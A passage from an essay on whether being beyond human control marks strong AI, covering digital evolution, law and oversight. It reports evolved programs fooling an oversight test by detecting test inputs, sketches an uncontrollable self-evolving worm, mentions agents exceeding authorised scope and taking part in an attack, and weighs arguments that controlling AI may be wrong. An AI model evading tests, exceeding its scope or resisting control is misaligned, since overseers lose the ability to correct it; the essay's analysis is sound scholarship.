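A program that mutates is harder for the definition to exclude. Ray notes in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that computer worms can copy themselves but not evolve. His own system, Tierra, is a virtual computer, which runs as software on another computer. Ray started it with one self-copying program of 80 instructions and let it make occasional errors. The copies competed for memory and processor time, and those that copied themselves more successfully became more common. Tens of thousands of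 different self-copying programs, none written by Ray, evolved from this ancestor. They included parasites that exploited other programs, then programs immune to the parasites, then parasites that got around the immunity.

Later researchers did not even supply the ancestor. *Computational Life* (2024) showed that self-copying programs tend to arise among random ones that interact and modify each other, without any explicit goal. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) added a task, which was to evaluate an assigned polynomial. The researchers filled a simulated world with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, and repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran them as one and split the result. Programs that evaluated the polynomial correctly got more of these interactions, but the researchers never copied a program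 themselves.

Programs that could both copy themselves and solve the task emerged anyway. The emulated processor has no multiplication instruction, so the programs needed loops to multiply. The earliest copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for a solution. More compact copiers then took over, using a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory. When Cicala and colleagues removed that instruction, programs evolved a loop that copies one byte at a time. The researchers chose the polynomials and the conditions, but nobody wrote the solutions.

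*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) argues that evolution meets the standard definition of creativity, although it lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity. A defender could insist that the evolving population as a whole thinks for itself, but then the natural evolution that produced flowers and wings did too, and few people who use the phrase mean that.

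Evolving programs can also defeat attempts to control them. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from copying themselves any faster. He tested every mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied faster than their parents. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. When he varied the inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck. He succeeded by tracking each lineage as the experiment ran and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

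This weakens the defender's best example of a system beyond control, the one that anticipates and defeats every attempt to stop it. Ofria's organisms didn't need to anticipate anything to look as if they were hiding from him, because only those that happened to pass his test left descendants.

All these programs were still under oversight because their owners could switch off the computers. Ray chose a virtual computer partly because self-copying programs that evolved in the machine code of real computers could be hard to eradicate. *Containment* explains that Tierra's organisms are "nothing but data" on any real machine. Ray also doubted that ordinary machine code could support much evolution, since almost any random change breaks a program.

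But someone could get around both obstacles by writing a worm that carries a copy of Tierra. The worm would spread across the internet by fixed rules, as Morris's did, while new organisms evolved inside the virtual computer on each infected machine. If it spread faster than people could remove it, the system would be beyond anyone's control and would keep creating structure nobody designed. It would satisfy both clauses, even if the control clause requires that nobody can stop it. But it would not think for itself, so the two clauses together are not sufficient for thinking.

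Raising the standard of novelty may not help. Ammon (2010), in *Informal Concepts in Machines*, calls a machine creative if it can go beyond the limits of any given formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules that a program can apply. His method starts from a list of functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and defines a new one:

g(n) = f_n(n) + 1

Given a list of functions f₁, f₂ and so on, the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 differs from f₁ when n is 1, from f₂ when n is 2, and so on, so it cannot be on the list. For example, if f₁ always gives 1, f₂ always gives 2 and so on, then g(n) = n + 1, which is not on the list because it is not constant. A machine can add g to the list and repeat the step forever.

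Ammon connects this ability with what Turing called initiative, which Turing thought intelligence needed in addition to discipline. But repeating the step takes only discipline, because the step is the same every time and a very short program can apply it to any list someone supplies.

### A mathematician in prison

Christopher Havens was serving more than two decades in prison for murder when he published a discovery in number theory. According to Scientific American's *Pioneering Advanced Math from Behind Bars*, he and three co-authors showed that a large class of fractions often keeps a regular structure after an algebraic transformation. Havens had no access to a computer, so he did the work by hand.

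One of Havens's co-authors, the Turin number theorist Umberto Cerruti, at first suspected him of being a crank. Cerruti's daughter, Marta Cerruti, writes that her father tested Havens with a problem and received a sheet of paper 120 centimetres long with a complicated formula on it. Cerruti checked the formula on his computer, found that it was correct, and invited Havens to join his work on continued fractions, which are fractions with further fractions nested in their denominators. Cerruti chose the topic, and according to the German broadcaster DW he also helped to write the proof in proper form, but Havens clearly did some of the thinking.

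The prison could watch Havens, discipline him and move him to a cell without paper. He was under far more oversight and governance than most people, and he still thought for himself. So thinking does not require freedom from that kind of control.

The defender's best reply is that the prison controlled what Havens did but not what he thought. The guards could take away his pencil, but they could not make him believe a false formula was true. An AI developer can come much closer to doing that, because it can read and change a model's weights. On this view, a system fails the control clause only if someone can control what it thinks.

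Thought and conduct do differ, but not sharply enough to support the reply. If the prison had stopped Havens's letters, he would not have learned about Cerruti's problem, and so would not have had many of his later thoughts.

A bigger difficulty is that the reply changes the test from whether a system is overseen to whether people have access to its internal states. Off switches, laws, fines and limits on what the system may do all control its conduct, so most of what people call governance becomes irrelevant to whether the system thinks. A company could also make its chatbot pass the new test by encrypting the weights and destroying the key, provided the chatbot could still run.

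Suppose a surgeon now invents a device that can rewrite anyone's beliefs, and keeps it in a locked cupboard near the prison. She never uses it, and Havens finishes his calculation exactly as he would have without it. If access to internal states rules out thinking, he stopped thinking for himself when she finished building the device, even though nothing in his head changed. Psychiatric drugs can already change what some patients believe, though less precisely, so this view would also imply that progress in medicine could gradually stop everyone from thinking, which would be very odd.

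Permitting Havens's thoughts would not make the surgeon their author, just as someone who could wipe a blackboard at any moment, but doesn't, has not written the proof on it. This holds even though the defender could answer that such complete power is different, because Havens would think each thought only with the surgeon's permission.

As in Frankfurt's case, whether anyone uses the power to control a system seems to matter more than whether anyone has it. An AI system that nobody edits while it works would then pass the test of freedom from programmed control, even if its developer could edit it. The fact that people can control a system would no longer show that it does not think.

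### Repairing the definition

One way to repair the definition is to require that the system act for its own reasons, as in List's account of causal control, instead of requiring that it be free from other people's control. This handles the hard cases well because the random number generator, the worm and the mutating program have no reasons, while Havens does, whether or not the surgeon's device exists. An inspector would also know to examine the whole AI system, because List ascribes free will to that system and not to the computer that runs it.

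But this repair leaves very little of the original definition. The control clause now requires control by the system rather than freedom from control by others. The creation clause becomes unnecessary, since people often act for their own reasons without producing anything new. List argues that the demand for explainable AI gives designers a reason to build systems with stable goals that affect what they do, because people can then understand why a system acted. If he is right, regulators who insist on explanations could encourage more systems that qualify as strong AI, which the original definition treats as incompatible with regulation. The repaired definition also no longer offers an easy test, which was the original's main attraction.

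One could also keep both clauses as indicators of thinking, which can be useful despite counterexamples. The strength of an indicator depends on how much more often it appears in systems that think than in systems that don't. Suppose an inspector starts with a 1% chance that a system thinks, and that escaping control is twice as common among thinking systems. Learning that the system has escaped control raises the chance to only about 2%. Nobody knows the real ratio, because there is no agreed collection of thinking machines to count.

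The table suggests that origination is the better indicator, since Havens passes and the thermostat, the generator and the worm all fail. Being impossible to stop seems almost useless as an indicator, though it might be worth more if the inspector also considered how a system escaped. Even then, Ofria's organisms show that getting past a guard is weak evidence of thought. Anyone who chooses this repair also still needs a separate account of what thinking for oneself is, since that is what the indicator is meant to detect.

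Both clauses of the definition could be matters of degree, since control and created structure both vary in amount. List also thinks that agency can be richer or narrower, so judgments about free will may come in degrees. A graded definition keeps more of the original wording than the other repairs, but it no longer draws a sharp line between strong AI and ordinary algorithms.

But it does not fix the definition's ranking. The worm that carries Tierra is much freer from oversight than Havens, and if it ran on enough machines, it might create more structure than he did. Any score that rises with both quantities would then rank the worm above him. A defender could avoid this by giving freedom from oversight no weight, but that amounts to dropping the control clause.

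The last repair is to define strong AI by general ability, as List and many others already do. People can test abilities without deciding what control means, and the definition sensibly excludes the thermostat, the mutating program and AlphaZero, which plays only board games. It also fits List's recommendation to define AI in general by what a system can do rather than by the technology inside it.

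There would still be borderline cases. List cites Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who expect people in later decades to recognise today's most advanced language models as the first true examples of artificial general intelligence. He contrasts them with Floridi, who thinks current systems show a new form of agency without human-like intelligence. But they at least disagree about what the systems can do and how to describe it, rather than about who has access to them.

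Defining strong AI by general ability keeps the term but drops the control clause, and creating new information counts as only one ability among many. This revised definition also doesn't determine whether a system thinks for itself, because a system might have very broad abilities and no goals of its own. Answering that question too would require adding the test of acting for one's own reasons, so the definition would involve two separate properties instead of the original one.

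## Using controllability to classify systems in law

Parts of the definition already have counterparts in legal tests that don't depend on whether the software thinks. The European Union decides which software counts as AI partly by whether people alone wrote its rules. The United States decides whether a picture made with AI can have copyright partly by how much control a person had over it.

### Software that follows rules written only by people

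The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system in Article 3(1) as one that runs on a machine, has some level of autonomy by design, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can affect its surroundings. The system may or may not adapt after deployment. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

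This exclusion resembles the authorship reading of the control clause. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) classify a spam filter that learns from labelled emails as an AI system. They exclude a database that lists every customer who bought a certain product last month, and a chess program that uses minimax with a scoring rule and has learned nothing from data.

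The boundary does not depend only on who wrote the rules, though. Doctors supplied the knowledge in early medical expert systems, but these systems still count as AI because they use it to draw conclusions about new patients. Some systems that learn fall outside the definition, such as software that predicts network traffic to allocate a satellite's bandwidth. The Commission reasons that such systems do not go beyond basic data processing, and it accepts many years of established use as a sign of this. A system could therefore become easier to exclude just by getting older, which is close to Pollack's complaint that researchers stop seeing solved problems as AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

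The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" sets a low standard. Recital 12 explains it as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and the Commission excludes only systems that work entirely under manual control. A system that answers a typed question meets the standard if nobody specified the exact answer. This is a weak form of operational autonomy, and a system can have it while someone watches, ready to switch it off.

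The Act also treats autonomy as a reason for oversight. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. By the definition's inference, complying would show that a system was an ordinary algorithm, but the Act would still classify it as a high-risk AI system.

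The Act's counterpart to the creation clause is even weaker. Article 3(1) lists new content as one kind of output, but a prediction is enough, so a spam filter qualifies as an AI system without creating anything. The Article does not mention thought or understanding. Qualifying also often has no practical consequences, because the Act's duties depend mainly on risk, and the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to be subject to none of these duties.

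### Control over a picture

American copyright law protects a work only if a human being is its author, so officials need to know when the user of an AI system is the author of its output. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that prompts alone do not give users enough control over current systems to make them authors. The Office illustrated this with a long prompt for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The system supplied a breed and pose that the prompt had not specified, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

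Control here means something like steering, because the user has to determine what the picture expresses, and predicting the exact result is less important. Jackson Pollock could not predict where every drop of paint would land, but he chose the colours and the number of layers, and he placed the paint with his own movements. Some image systems let users fix a starting number so that the same prompt gives nearly the same picture each time, but a user who can repeat a picture has not necessarily chosen what is in it.

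The Office compares revising a prompt to rolling dice again. The comparison seems too strong for some systems, since repeated feedback helped users steer two of the language models that Cheng and colleagues tested. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make the user the author. The Office accepts that better tools could change its conclusion.

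Two people can also get different legal results from the same system. The artist Kris Kashtanova gave an AI system a hand-drawn illustration as well as a prompt. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the resulting picture, but only for the human work still visible in it, such as the outline of a mask and the arrangement of some rose stems. By the Office's reasoning, someone who typed only the prompt would have received no protection for the picture. The Office stresses that the distinction between assisting a person and standing in for one depends on how people use a system, not on its inherent characteristics, which would presumably include whether it thinks.

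The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture, naming his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and stating that it had created the picture autonomously. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal because the Copyright Act requires a human author. The court did not decide whether using the machine made Thaler himself the author, because he had already given up that argument.

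Thaler then appealed to the Supreme Court, which declined the case without comment on 2 March 2026, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The refusal therefore stands, but the Court could still consider the human authorship requirement in a future case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

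The appeals court wrote that "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything" as a premise in its reading of a rule about joint authors. It did not investigate whether the Creativity Machine had a mind, and several of its other reasons had nothing to do with minds. For example, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some of an author's rights can pass to a widow or children.

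The D.C. Circuit also mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*, whose intelligence it considered comparable to a human's, and left such cases to Congress and the Copyright Office. Under the court's interpretation, a machine could think as well as a person and still not be an author. Its opinion quotes a 1978 commission that called the computer an "inert instrument" able to do only what people direct it to do, a view very close to Lovelace's remark. The court used the commission's view as evidence of what Congress had meant by "author" in 1976, not as a description of modern AI.

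### Governing by rules and by mechanism

*The Morality of Law* (1964), a classic work by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, suggests that being governable can be evidence of thought. Fuller tells the story of a king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways, including keeping his rules secret, applying them to past actions, contradicting himself and demanding the impossible. Nobody can use such rules to decide what to do. Fuller argued that governing people by rules assumes that they are, or can become, responsible agents who can understand and follow rules.

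The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a related point in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Someone who only observes traffic may treat a red light as a sign that cars will probably stop, much as clouds are a sign of rain. Drivers treat the light as a reason to stop, and they criticise those who don't. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view.

Fuller and Hart wrote about people, but their accounts support an argument about machines. If governing by rules works by giving someone a rule to understand and apply, then only something that can understand and apply rules can be governed this way. Evidence that a system can be governed by rules is therefore evidence that it is an agent, which is the opposite of what the definition implies.

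This argument does not apply to control by mechanism. A town can slow lorries by putting up a speed limit sign or by requiring a device that cuts the engine's fuel supply above a certain speed. The sign works only if the driver can read it and understand that it applies to her, whereas the device works without the engine understanding anything. The driver can also ignore the sign, and then the police can blame her.

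*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote that machines that work properly are more than law-abiding because they are "embodiments of law". A pocket calculator, for instance, follows the rules of arithmetic without deciding whether to obey them.

Law governs both things that think and things that don't, so the fact that people can govern a system doesn't by itself show whether it thinks. A defender of the definition could reply that law governs bridges, which understand nothing, by making engineers follow safety rules. This example shows that law can govern something that isn't an agent, but it doesn't justify the inference, because law also governs the engineers, who do think. To learn anything about a system's mind from the fact that people can govern it, an inspector has to find out how they do it.

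### AI agents that follow the law

Some recent proposals would make AI agents more like the driver than the engine. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. They are concerned with agents that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, and so could do things that would be illegal if a person did them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that such an agent would refuse to act illegally even when breaking the law would benefit the person or company it works for. The proposal draws on the law of agency, which assumes that human agents, such as employees, keep their own duty to obey the law whatever their employers want.

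O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that before officials entrust AI agents with government power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when someone instructs them not to.

Suppose a company orders its accounting agent to hide a debt from the auditors, and the agent refuses. The company has less control over the agent than it wanted, but the law governs the agent more effectively. The refusal counts towards strong AI if control means that the company can steer the agent, but suggests an ordinary algorithm if control means that the law can govern it.

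The refusal may not show that the agent understands the law. A programmer could have blocked any transaction that leaves a debt out of the accounts, which would again be control by mechanism. An inspector could learn more by giving the agent a new regulation in ordinary language and checking how it handles cases the regulation does not list. For example, she could ban flights between cities less than three hours apart by train, then ask the agent to arrange a journey during a rail strike. An agent that understood the ban's purpose might ask whether it still applied, instead of booking a train that would not run.

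A sceptic could object that the agent follows rules only because developers trained it to, but parents and schools train children to follow rules too. The objection is stronger if the agent only imitates the text that a rule-follower would write. The inspector would then need to check whether the rule affects the agent's actions as well as its writing. Even a good result would be evidence that the agent understands the rule, but wouldn't prove it.

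Lawyers would still have other problems to solve. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that concepts such as intent and mens rea (the guilty mind that many crimes require) do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems. It also warns that an action that is harmless when a person does it may be harmful when AI systems do it much faster or on a much larger scale. Laws written for people may therefore be inadequate even when an AI system follows them perfectly.

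### If a law adopted the definition

A law might impose special duties on strong AI, define it as the proposal does, and interpret control as oversight. Under that law, if a fault locked a delivery company out of the agent that creates its new route plans, the agent would count as strong AI until engineers restored access. Its classification would change with the company's oversight even though the agent stayed the same, as with the chatbot whose owner lost the password.

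This is somewhat sensible, since laws often relax requirements when an owner adds safeguards. But suppose one of the special duties is to maintain a working off switch. As soon as the switch works, the agent is no longer strong AI and the duty lapses. The company can then remove the switch, which makes the agent strong AI again and brings back the duty.

The duty is also impossible to meet, because an agent counts as strong AI only if people cannot stop it, and a company operating such an agent is already breaking the law. Requiring the impossible is one of King Rex's eight mistakes. A sympathetic judge might treat the duty as a ban on strong AI, which companies could obey by not releasing any. But they would then have to predict before release whether people would be able to stop a system later, and the definition only classifies it by whether they can stop it now. The EU avoids this problem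 by requiring oversight of high-risk systems, whether or not anyone has lost control of them.

Developers could also use the classification to avoid responsibility. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can be responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning may have neither, so it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible. If an agent emptied its customers' bank accounts, its developer could point out that the law classified the agent as beyond control. If the law classified the agent as an ordinary algorithm instead, the developer could call it only a tool and blame the customers who used it.

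Courts do not have to accept either argument. In many legal systems, a tiger's keeper has to pay for the injuries it causes even if she took every precaution and could not control what it did. Robert Morris could not stop his worm, but the Second Circuit upheld his conviction because the law required only that he intended to access computers without authorisation, not that he intended the damage. Matthias's argument is a greater problem for moral blame than for compensation. Even for blame, it matters that developers who cannot predict what an agent will do still choose whether to release it.

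### Autonomy as a design choice

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from its capability. They describe five levels, defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent when she needs it. An approver lets the agent work but has to agree to certain steps, while an observer can do little more than watch and use an emergency off switch.

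A developer could therefore sell the same model as a programming assistant that asks permission before every command and as an agent that works alone all night. Both would have the same weights and could write equally good code. If freedom from human control were part of what makes something strong AI, the developer could move the model closer to strong AI by removing the permission requests, even though this seems unlikely to bring it closer to thinking for itself.

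In practice, capability can affect autonomy, because a more capable agent may find a way around the approval step, much as some agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026. Feng and colleagues suggest certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would be useful only if somebody tested whether the agent stayed within that level when it had an opportunity to exceed it.

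### Whether it is right to control a thinking machine

The inference also raises a moral problem. Chin and colleagues summarise a 2022 paper in which Nyholm challenges the common assumption that control over AI is good and losing it is bad. He argues that self-control is usually good but control over others is not, with slavery as an example. Some forms of control over AI might therefore be wrong, particularly if an AI system could think and had its own interests. Vacek replied in 2023 that limited but considerable control over AI is desirable. The two views may be compatible, since people sometimes have good reason to restrain someone they have no right to own.

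Anyone who infers that a system does not think because it can be controlled has no reason to ask Nyholm's question, whether controlling it wrongs a thinking being. Tighter control would only strengthen the conclusion that it does not think. A slave owner could have used the same reasoning about the enslaved philosopher in Wiener's example, taking the man's obedience as proof that he had no mind of his own. An owner should not be able to make a being fail the test for moral consideration by controlling it more tightly.

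### Loss of control as a warning sign

Regulators still have a good reason to care about controllability, because a system that people cannot stop in time can do great harm even if it does not think. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes while its staff tried to find the problem. The European Commission similarly advises providers to consider a system's level of autonomy when planning human oversight.

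The creation clause can add to the warning. When a system produces results unlike anything in its tests, those tests are a poor guide to what it will do next. If people also cannot stop it, they cannot limit the damage from a harmful result. AlphaZero raises only the first problem, unpredictable results, and the Morris worm raises only the second, lack of control. The worm that carries Tierra raises both, and a regulator would be right to treat it as an emergency.

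A regulator can test for this warning sign more directly than for thought. She could arrange for an agent to start doing something forbidden in a safe copy of its usual environment, without telling the operator when, and measure how long the operator takes to notice and stop it. OpenAI's late discovery of its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack showed that noticing quickly matters as much as being able to switch the agent off. The test result would depend on the operator's staff and equipment as well as on the agent, so it would be a poor measure of whether the agent thinks. It would still be useful to a regulator, who can order the operator to hire more staff or install a better alarm.
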